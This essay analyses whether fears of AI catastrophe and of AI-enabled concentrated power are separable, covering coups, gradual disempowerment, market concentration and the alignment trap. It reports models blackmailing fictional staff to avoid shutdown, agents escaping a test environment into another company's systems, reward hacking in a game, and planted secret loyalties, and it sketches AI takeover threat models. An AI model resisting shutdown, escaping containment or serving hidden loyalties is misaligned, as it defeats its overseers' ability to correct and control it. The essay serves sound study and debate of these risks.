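# Concentrated power and AI catastrophe: whether the two concerns can be separated, and how each is used to justify the other

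## The two concerns and how they came into conflict

Two fears recur in public debate about advanced artificial intelligence. One is AI catastrophe, meaning civilisation-scale harm, up to human extinction, caused either by AI systems acting outside human control or by people using them. The other is concentrated power, meaning control over economic, political or military decisions by so few people that others cannot check or remove them. Many people hold both fears. But some critics of the AI companies think that warnings of extinction mostly help the companies that issue them, and some of the people who issue the warnings think that spreading powerful AI widely to prevent monopoly would give dangerous tools to anyone who wanted them.

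The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell raised both concerns together as early as 2014. In a passage quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), they wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. They treated concentrated power as a near-term concern and catastrophe as a distant one. The heads of the leading AI companies now place the two closer together in time.

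### The fear of catastrophe

The best-known expression of this fear is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but the announcement posted as *statement on ai extinction signed by agi labs top academics* noted that no Meta executives did.

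The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so people worried about quite different dangers could sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of "numerous pathways" to harm on that scale, and Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that his list included people using AI to create bioweapons. That is an example of misuse, one of the two main fears. The other is loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes.

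Worry about loss of control starts with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend it to pursue. Developers reward behaviour in training, but the system may learn something other than what they had in mind. In an example from Brookings, researchers wanted a software agent to win a computer race but rewarded it for game points, and it learned to go in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish. This is harmless in a game, but Bengio is concerned about much more capable systems, which would form their own intermediate goals while pursuing the ones their developers set. He thinks survival is the most dangerous of these, because a system trying to survive has a reason to resist the people who might switch it off.

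Dario Amodei holds a milder version in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei rejects the claim that training must make such a system seek power, because tidy arguments about how AI will behave have often turned out wrong. He starts from a weaker premise, that models already show a wide range of strange, unintended behaviour, including deception and cheating. He expects some of this behaviour to be coherent and persistent and some to be destructive, with the damage growing as models become more capable.

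Amodei cites experiments in support. In a laboratory test, Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude that they were going to shut it down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button, and models from other leading companies often did the same. Critics object that the test practically invites this behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may also invite it, in ways developers will recognise only in hindsight. That is a fair reason to worry, but it does not show how likely the worst outcome is, and Amodei does not claim that it does.

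The same kind of failure happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, on a much smaller scale. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction) left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was very far from a catastrophe, but the barrier meant to contain the agents failed.

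Misuse can happen without any such failure, because a terrorist would want a system that does exactly what its user asks. Amodei compares a perfectly obedient AI to a country of mercenaries. He worries most about biology. A pathogen spreads by itself once released, while defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and quickly get that treatment to very large numbers of people. Cyberattacks worry him less because they are less likely to kill and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

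### The fear of concentrated power

This fear also covers several things, which differ a good deal in gravity. The mildest is market concentration, in which a few firms hold most of the sales or capacity in a market. It can lead to concentrated power but is not the same thing, because a firm with most of a market still answers to courts, regulators and legislators as long as they are strong enough to make it. Training the most capable models of the time takes a great deal of money and hardware, and the few firms that do it are known as frontier developers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the 'overnight' and accidental* (Angelo, 2026) describes a handful of laboratories in the United States and China as dominating the field. Amodei, who runs one of them, told an interviewer in February 2026 that the concentration made him "at least somewhat uncomfortable" and had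 come about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

Money on that scale also buys political influence. Angelo cites an estimate that record investment in AI added about $550 billion to the net worth of American technology billionaires in 2025, and Amodei has written of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the outsize political influence that would come with them. One form of such influence is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its rules or regulators to serve itself instead of the public. This power is still indirect, because officials make the decisions, and voters can in principle replace those officials.

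A power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to take or keep power without legitimate process, removes that possibility. Amodei explains why AI might make this easier. Every autocrat so far has needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out orders, and there are limits to what they will do. AI systems would do the work without such limits. His example is an army of autonomous drones that one person, or a handful, could operate without anyone else's cooperation. He adds that an AI able to read a whole population's communications could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.

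Solving alignment in the technical sense would let engineers make a system serve someone's intentions, but it would not settle whose intentions the system should serve. It would therefore not help with concentrated power, and might make the problem worse, since drones that reliably follow orders are more useful to a tyrant than unreliable ones.

Many people fear that governments will seize power in this way. Amodei does too, but he also names AI companies as a tier of risk, while conceding that it is "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company". These companies control large data centres, train the frontier models and know best how to use them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what a takeover would require would be illegal for them or at least look very suspicious.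 But he says they could do some of it anyway, for instance by using their products to brainwash their customers. He adds that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough to restrain them.

This is unusual for a chief executive to publish, but it has limits. Amodei gives his list in order of severity, and AI companies come last, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI industries, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He wants to cut off China's supply of chips and data centres, but for AI companies he proposes close scrutiny and suggests that public promises, such as not to stockpile military hardware, may have value.

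Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has named the same two dangers. In posts of 14 September 2026, which ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) quotes, he wrote that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or that one country or laboratory could end up with too much power. A month later he described a more specific scenario to his staff, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência*, which relays a report in The Information based on people familiar with the talk. In that scenario, a company whose AI had learned to improve itself would use its lead to keep every rival from catching up, or in his phrase to melt everyone else's GPUs, the processors on which AI runs. He called the prospect terrible. The account is second-hand, but it agrees with what he has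 said in public.

### The quarrel from 2015 to 2026

The two fears have been entangled since today's AI industry began. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly so that no single company would control advanced AI. By 2021 some of its staff had left to found Anthropic, which has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading companies, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and the extinction statement followed in May. Ever since that statement, the heads of AI companies have been accused of talking up extinction to win attention, investment and rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

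In July 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank whose donors include Meta, wrote that governments at that year's AI summit in Paris had moved away from existential risk. It approved of the shift because it considered systems that could pose such a risk still remote and other harms more urgent. Its confidence about timing now looks misplaced, and the argument over existential risk returned in 2026 with more money at stake. When Amodei published his January essay, Tangermann replied in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human* that AI leaders have much to gain from frightening their investors, and pointed out that Anthropic was then seeking funds at a valuation of $350 billion. In February, Amodei told an interviewer that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest".

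By August the companies themselves were in dispute. Altman complained on a podcast about people so alarmed by the risks that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* interpreted the remark as aimed at Amodei and connected it with open weights, the practice of publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. OpenAI had released two such models and Anthropic none. But Altman supported Amodei in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models by agreement or by law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted a coordinated slowdown. Infobae reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed one on the condition that no handful of entities could control the mechanism.

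Agreement on a slower pace did not settle the question of trust. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay and noted that the essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The delay can be read as a sacrifice, though the recent debut can be read as a motive. People had already taken sides before the essay appeared. A few days earlier, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) had criticized the whole enterprise in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Amodei had just insisted that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and Lovely replied that the companies are racing to build machines that replace people and that no one voted for this.

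The companies' leaders admit that precautions against one danger can make the other worse. Altman writes of a "narrow middle path" between them. Amodei, quoted by Tangermann, warns that terrorists using AI could kill millions, and that overreacting to this risk could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. He sees the same difficulty among nations, because taking time to build AI safely conflicts with what he considers the need for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. Neither man concludes that he should stop building AI. Their critics suspect that this is a convenient conclusion for people who own the companies. Two questions remain whatever anyone's motives are: whether a person can reasonably accept one concern and reject the other, and whether acting on one makes the other danger worse.

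## What it means for the two concerns to be separate

People who agree that the two concerns are separate may still mean different things by it. Five meanings matter here:

- The concerns are logically separate if one fear can come true without the other.
- They are statistically separate if learning that one danger is real does not change the odds of the other.
- They are evidentially separate if the case for one does not rest on the case for the other.
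- They are motivationally separate if a person can sincerely hold one without holding the other.
- They are practically separate if people can reduce one danger without making the other worse.

A writer can easily prove that two concerns are logically separate, meaning that either can arise without the other, and then claim that they are unrelated in practice. A cough and a fever are logically separate, since many people have only one of them, but they occur together often enough that a doctor who hears a cough still checks for a fever.

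### Four cases

Logical separation is the easiest to establish, because it takes only possible cases, and they needn't be likely.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes how a president could stage a coup with an army of AI systems that obey him and not the law. Small forces have overthrown governments before, including sixty troops in Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Such plots can succeed if the rest of the army stays out of the way, and a president with an obedient machine army would need even fewer human soldiers. If he seized power and ruled his one country for life, this would be concentrated power in the full sense, but the AI would be doing exactly what he wanted, and civilisation would carry on.

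A lone attacker who used AI to design a virus and start a pandemic could cause a catastrophe without ruling anybody. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) worried that genetic technology would let a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" make a virus that stays hidden for a long time and then kills on a huge scale. When a lone attacker can do this, power is, if anything, spread too widely. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) imagined a technology that gives immense destructive power to a large number of individuals, with no effective defence. He argued that in a large enough population, somebody will use it.

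Humans could also lose control without any human gaining it. Suppose thousands of companies and public offices each replace their staff with AI systems because the systems are cheaper, and any that hold back fall behind. No person or single AI plans the result. Eventually people decide very little and can no longer protest by withholding their labour. Researchers call this a form of gradual disempowerment. Bostrom included something similar among his existential risks: harmful competition within "a large ecology of machine intelligences".

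A single company could sell all the world's AI and make only safe products. As long as the law could still restrain the company, this would be only market concentration, not concentrated power or catastrophe. If the company grew so powerful that no one could restrain it, it would hold concentrated power, even if its products still harmed no one. Existing companies are far from that, at least in size. Hadshar puts the revenue of Walmart, the largest, at about 0.6% of world GDP.

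So each danger can occur without the other. We can't infer from this how often that would happen, and the claim rests on the assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as a catastrophe.

### When a tyranny counts as a catastrophe

Many people who study the worst outcomes call them existential catastrophes, a term usually defined to cover more than extinction. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He put two different futures in the same class because both would achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In one, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to set up a repressive world government.

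Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also includes tyranny. He defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). This can be extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. On definitions like these, a permanent world tyranny is a form of existential catastrophe rather than something separate from it.

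A good reason to define the term broadly is that a definition limited to extinction leaves out futures that seem about as bad, such as an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery. Greaves (2023) makes this point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She adds that even people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad would probably count such a takeover as a catastrophe.

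But the broad definition depends on two things that people can't simply observe. One is permanence. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime that wants to last would have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home, and social change. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted world takeover who sees a regime that looks permanent but can't be certain that it is. If a catastrophe requires that the value of the future is in fact lost, nobody can yet say with confidence that the takeover is one. She therefore also considers definitions based on expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. By that standard, the takeover could be a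 catastrophe on the day it happened, even if the regime later fell.

The other is a judgement of value. Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that his concept is partly evaluative, because someone has to decide which futures are badly flawed. Hadshar lists some reasons why rule by a few might be tolerable. AI could produce enough wealth for everyone to live well, and rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to torture dissidents. She finds these arguments weak, but someone who accepted them would not consider such a regime a catastrophe, even though power was concentrated.

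Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question. Readers cannot tell from such a figure how much of the risk comes from tyranny. People can also use the definition to say that their work on existential risk covers concentrated power when it does so only in name. Bostrom observed that most discussion up to then had been about extinction alone.

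Even with clear definitions, it may be hard to tell whether people or AI systems are in charge. 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration, gradual disempowerment and catastrophic misuse as separate problems, but Hadshar says there is no clean distinction between humans concentrating power with AI and AI systems concentrating it for themselves. In her scenario, AI systems draft a government council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news, always slightly in favour of the company that built them. If the systems had favoured their own goals instead, people outside the company might not have noticed the difference.

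### Why the dangers can rise together

Two dangers can be logically separate and still tend to appear together. For example, suppose rapid AI progress is as likely as not, and that it makes both dangers more likely to be "live". A danger is live when conditions would allow it to happen soon, whether or not it ever does.

| | Chance of this pace | Loss of control is live | A power grab is live |
|---|---|---|---|
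| Rapid progress | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No rapid progress | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Suppose also that a power grab and loss of control are independent given the pace of progress. If someone already knows that progress is rapid and puts the probability of a power grab at 30%, news about loss of control will not change that estimate.

Most people don't know the pace in advance. For them, the chance that a power grab is live is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 17.5%, and the chance that loss of control is live is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 11%. If they learn that loss of control is live, rapid progress becomes about 91% likely, because the rapid case accounts for 10 of the 11 percentage points. The chance of a live power grab then rises to 0.91 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.05, or about 28%. Likewise, learning that a power grab is live would raise the chance that loss of control is live from 11% to about 17%.

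Neither danger caused the other here. The news changed the odds only because it was evidence about the pace of progress. The numbers are made up, but any common cause that makes both dangers more likely will have this effect unless something else works against it. Hadshar mentions something that might: people who want power may hesitate to use AI they suspect of turning on them. Suppose this halved the chance of a power grab whenever progress was rapid and loss of control was live. The overall chance of a live power grab would then be 16%, and learning that loss of control was live would lower it to about 14%. So whether the dangers rise together is an empirical question. The case that they rise together depends on how strong their shared causes are.

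A lasting human tyranny and a lasting AI takeover probably exclude each other, because either the rulers control the machines or they don't. Until one of them becomes permanent, though, the risk of each can rise at the same time, so a person can consistently believe that the two dangers grow together and that at most one of them will be the final outcome.

It also means that preventing one outcome may leave room for the other. Bostrom made the general point that one existential catastrophe can pre-empt another that would have been worse. In the original example, both dangers are present about 3% of the time. In those cases, engineers who keep the AI under control still haven't stopped the person who wants to rule with it. But most of the risk in the example comes from cases where only one danger is present, and preventing it there is a clear gain.

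### What the case for each concern rests on

One way to test evidential separation is to remove the evidence for one concern and see what remains of the other. Suppose engineers proved tomorrow that AI systems always do what their owners intend. The blackmail tests and the escape of OpenAI's agents would no longer be much reason to fear loss of control. But there would still be reason to fear a power grab, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers now need. Suppose instead that every government and company had checks on its leaders that no one could evade. That would remove most of the reason to fear a power grab, but an AI system with goals of its own could still escape.

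In their extreme forms, both fears depend on AI becoming very capable. Hadshar concedes that abilities such as persuasion and AI research may have a low ceiling, in which case no developer could gain and keep a large lead. A system with such limits would also be less likely to overpower humanity. Anyone who doubts that AI will become that capable therefore has a reason to discount both fears, and in that respect the evidence for them is not separate.

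People can fear lasting tyranny without assuming anything about AI, however. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, "The Totalitarian Threat", which barely mentions AI. Caplan argues that succession was the weak point of totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, but Khrushchev then released most of the slave labourers and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets. New leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, and its officials would have no outside world to compare it with.

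Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. Together, these estimates imply that the chance of a single world state is at most 20%, which doesn't fit well with his statement that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". Caplan offers the figures to discipline debate, not as measurements, and they are useful for exposing this kind of tension.

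He considers brain scans, genetic screening and longer lifespans as ways for a regime to solve the problem of succession, but he does not explore how AI could do the same. Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dead dictator's values permanently. If she is right, AI strengthens an existing case for fearing tyranny that did not depend on AI.

### Who holds which concern

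Some people sincerely hold one concern without the other. Caplan was mildly concerned about world tyranny but not about AI. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that the book had failed to scare him and that, of all the dangers in it, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. He thought world tyranny was more likely than most people suppose, but he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

Caplan feared world government, not AI in the hands of the powerful. Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one nation or bloc subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. So on the narrower question of power gained through AI, Caplan's 2008 position belongs with those who fear neither concentrated power nor AI catastrophe. The general argument for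 that position is that AI will not become powerful enough to cause either, or that existing institutions will cope. Hadshar sets out a version of this argument about concentrated power but does not accept it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come close to the opposite combination. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, including the people who built it. If that is right, a would-be dictator who builds one would never get to rule. This is a reason not to worry about a power grab by that route, but it doesn't commit them to thinking that lesser concentrations of power are harmless. Other people reach the position for different reasons. In online discussion of Hadshar's profile, for example, some have argued that even rule by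 one person would be tolerable in a world of great abundance, and better than letting everyone have AI that can design weapons.

80,000 Hours holds both concerns, ranking an AI takeover as the most pressing problem and extreme power concentration as among the most pressing. Amodei and Altman also profess both, though how much their commercial interests should count against them is a separate question.

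| | Fears concentrated power | Has little fear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fears AI catastrophe | 80,000 Hours; Amodei; Altman | Yudkowsky and Soares, on power grabs by superintelligence |
| Has little fear of it | Caplan, on world government | Caplan, on power gained through AI |

A person can therefore be motivated by one concern and not the other, but someone who expects very capable AI and fears only one of the dangers still has to explain why. To fear a power grab and not loss of control, a person must believe that people will be able to make such systems obey. To fear loss of control and not a power grab, a person must believe that the systems will obey nobody, that institutions will restrain their owners, or that rule by a few would be bearable. These views are all possible, but they are claims about engineering and politics that need their own support, and the fact that the two fears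 differ does not support them.

### Reducing one danger without worsening the other

Whether the two concerns can be separated in practice depends on the measure proposed against catastrophe. Caplan considered the most drastic one, a world government formed to protect humanity from some danger. He warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for it, and that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever large movements believe in a grave danger that only great sacrifices can avert. By his figures, going from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of a lasting tyranny, so unification would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of some equally bad catastrophe by more than that. Caplan accepts that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he also thinks an eternity of totalitarianism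 might be worse than extinction, in which case unification would have to reduce the risk of extinction by even more. His critics can answer that some dangers are large enough to justify unification, so the disagreement is about how large those dangers are and whether anything less would deal with them.

Concentrating power could reduce the risk of catastrophe in two ways. Hadshar accepts that a single AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, and that misuse of dangerous technology would be much less likely if only one actor had it. But she also thinks the struggle to become that actor could make everyone involved more reckless.

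Other measures may reduce both dangers. Independent checks on what a model has been trained to pursue can reveal secret loyalty to an executive as well as goals that nobody intended. Better security at AI companies concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI capabilities, but it also makes it harder for insiders to tamper with a model so that it serves them. Hadshar expects the second effect to be larger. Government oversight can give officials the power to stop a company from seizing control, but it may also make it easier for those officials to seize control themselves.

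## How the two dangers share causes and affect each other

Some precautions work against both dangers because the dangers share causes. The most important cause is that AI could do the work that rulers have always depended on other people to do.

### Doing without human cooperation

With the army of drones Amodei describes, a dictator would not need soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. But a dictator also needs workers to produce something to tax, and workers can strike. If AI ran the country's offices and factories, the dictator would not need those workers either.

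An AI system acting against human wishes would face much the same obstacle. People make its chips and supply its data centres with power, and it can't do much in the physical world unless somebody carries out its instructions. Those people could stop it by stopping work. If machines did their jobs, people could no longer stop either a general or an AI system in this way.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the human version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They name three conditions that would make a coup easier. Leaders could staff the army and the state with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people buy and trust. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, to design weapons or to break into their opponents' computers.

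All of this would also help an AI that had escaped control. Once AI systems staff a ministry, there may be no official left to notice that the orders have become strange. Inspectors who miss a deliberately planted loyalty will probably also miss a goal the AI acquired by accident. If only a dozen people may use a system, nobody else can see it misbehave. Anyone who creates these conditions makes both kinds of takeover easier, though we can't tell from this how likely anyone is to attempt a coup.

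*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone trying to seize it. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and a company has to sell what people want and can afford. These incentives weaken as AI takes over the work. People may keep the vote, but officials lose less by ignoring them. The effects also spread from the economy to politics, since companies that grow rich on AI can lobby for laws that favour replacing more people.

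Political scientists have described something similar in states that are funded by oil and need little from their citizens, though they disagree about how strong the effect is. Norway was a robust democracy before it had oil and remained one afterwards, so existing institutions might protect people who are no longer needed, at least for a time. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegians for almost everything except oil, while the paper is about a world in which governments depend on their citizens for very little.

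### Whether AI tends towards few suppliers

If machines replace soldiers and officials, the number of companies supplying the machines matters a great deal. Some legal scholars and economists think AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain the case for this view and argue against it.

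A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can produce the total output Q for less than two firms could by splitting it. That is, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two firms' shares of Q. AI seems to fit, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. If training costs F and each answer costs c, one firm can serve the whole market for F + cQ, but two firms that each train a model need 2F + cQ between them. Network effects may also favor a single firm, because a popular model collects more data from its users, and the data improve the model, which attracts more users.

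Goldstein and Salib answer that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They suggest figures of about $1 billion to train a leading model and $5 billion to run it, against revenue of more than $10 billion. A second firm would then raise the cost of serving the same customers from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by about 17%. One firm would still cost less than two, so by these figures the market is still a natural monopoly, though a weak one. But it is profitable enough to cover some duplicated spending easily, and several firms do compete in it. Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

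They also doubt that user data still matter much. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models mainly by having them practise on hard problems in virtual environments, which engineers can build without having many users.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about fast followers, firms that match the leaders a little later for much less money. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat the result for about $5 million.

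They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, but also an Epoch analysis in which the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. If both rates hold, matching the best model of two years ago costs less than 2% of what the leader is paying now, while matching the best model of six months ago costs about 35%. DeepSeek did much better than these rates imply, so they may be too pessimistic for followers, but following closely is still expensive.

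The essay is about antitrust, where prices are the right thing to look at. Goldstein and Salib have good evidence that ordinary customers will be able to choose among sellers. But someone planning a coup would want a system that the defenders lack, and a six-month lead might be enough. A developer can also keep its best model for itself, in which case it doesn't matter how easily customers can switch. Goldstein and Salib set aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, where a supplier might be able to cut off every AI company at once. And in their illustrative future, AI companies have thin profit margins and no monopoly power but are still "immensely powerful".

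### How each danger feeds the other

Concentration can make a catastrophe more likely through secrecy. If one company or government office has the only advanced system, the few people who see its test results may also be the people whose careers depend on releasing it. Concentration also creates a single point of failure, because one flaw or theft would affect every institution that uses the system. Having several suppliers helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In the blackmail experiments, models from competing companies misbehaved in the same way, presumably because the companies use similar training methods.

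A catastrophe can in turn concentrate power, since people accept emergency measures when they are frightened. The day after the Reichstag fire in 1933, Germany's president signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and it stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell. But lasting concentration isn't inevitable, since many governments gave up most of the powers they had taken during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI disaster might be harder to recover from politically, because the government would probably need help from the companies that understood the technology, and more AI might be the most effective tool for restoring order.

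Dispersing AI among many developers and users also has dangers, most obviously misuse. In early December 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in code-breaking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that AI will crack things in ways nobody has considered, and that some of the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. A large lead gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers catch up. But it also gives a few companies abilities that nobody else has, which is one of the conditions for a coup described in Forethought's report.

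The other danger is racing. With many developers, each has to worry that caution will only let a less careful rival win. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI as saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September 2026 pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has an interest in describing the pause as harmful to itself, but any developer that can't see what its rivals are doing would face the difficulty it describes.

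Racing can also lead back to concentrated power, because every company in the race hopes to win. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. On this reading, Anthropic would then stop, use its lead to do alignment research, and finally gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23, who writes under a pseudonym, objects that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. If so, the company would have sped up the race without gaining the time that was supposed to justify it.

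The essayist Scott Alexander has defended leaving room for a similar plan, in which the good companies build dangerous AI as early as possible, make it safer and release it just before reckless rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on his blog in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compared Alexander's plan with a crudely nationalistic call for American dominance and concluded that the two differ in tone but recommend nearly the same actions. A rival who sees only the acceleration can't verify the intentions behind it and will speed up either way, although those intentions do matter to what happens after someone wins.

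### The alignment trap

Alignment research is supposed to prevent catastrophe. Some critics argue that it makes concentrated power more dangerous, and they sometimes call this the alignment trap. The argument goes like this:

1. Rulers have never had complete power, because the people who carry out their orders can refuse or do the job badly.
2. AI systems could replace most of those people.
3. Alignment makes AI systems reliably do what their commanders want.
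4. A few people will command the most capable systems, and those who most want power will use them to get it.
5. So success at alignment removes limits on whoever is in command.

Plenty of history supports the claim that rulers depend on people. Whether AI can replace those people depends on its future abilities, and whether a few people will be in command depends on the market, the law, and whether courts and legislatures are willing to act. Some proponents add that alignment speeds up AI development, because customers pay more for systems that do as they're told. A few conclude that researchers should keep their safety methods to themselves. That seems a poor remedy, since only the companies and governments that already had the methods would then be able to control their AI systems.

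A common reply is that AI that nobody can control would also gather power, but for itself. Power would end up concentrated either way, so aligned AI should be compared with unaligned AI, not with a world in which power stays where it is. Let u be the chance that unaligned AI takes over, and q the chance that a person or small group takes over with aligned AI. Let h be the badness of a human takeover relative to an AI takeover, so that h = 1 if they are equally bad. The expected harm is u if alignment fails and q × h if it succeeds. Successful alignment therefore increases expected harm only if q × h is greater than u.

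Suppose u is 40% and q is 10%. A human takeover would have to be more than four times as bad as an AI takeover for success at alignment to do net harm. If u is only 5%, it would have to be just over half as bad. These numbers are invented, and the formula makes failure at alignment look better than it is, because it ignores the use a usurper could get out of unreliable AI. But it implies that someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely has more reason to fear alignment research than someone who thinks it is the main danger.

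Another reply is that alignment need not mean obedience to one person. Developers could train a system to obey the law, or to refuse to help anyone, including the company's own executives, seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar. Anthropic says that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, which limits the model and some of what users could ask of it.

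I think that would be a real safeguard, but there are two difficulties with it.

Whoever controls the training of a system that refuses illegitimate orders can train the refusal out again, so somebody still has to watch the training. The system also needs some idea of which orders are legitimate, and it may be wrong. If it only declines to take part, people can still correct it or switch it off. But a system that actively resists a commander it considers a usurper may one day resist people who have every right to correct it, which would be loss of control.

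### Whether a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover

People disagree widely about h, the relative badness of the two takeovers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, and on that view nearly any human ruler would be preferable. A human ruler would probably want other people around and might care about some of them. Rulers can also change their minds, and they die, although AI might continue their policies.

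Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coups report, argued in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) that this confidence may be misplaced. Developers train AI systems to be helpful and to respect moral norms, and many people fall well short of those norms. Those who seize absolute power are likely to be worse than average. Tyrants have also hated particular groups and wanted them to suffer, whereas an AI with some strange goal might kill people in its way but would have no obvious reason to torment them.

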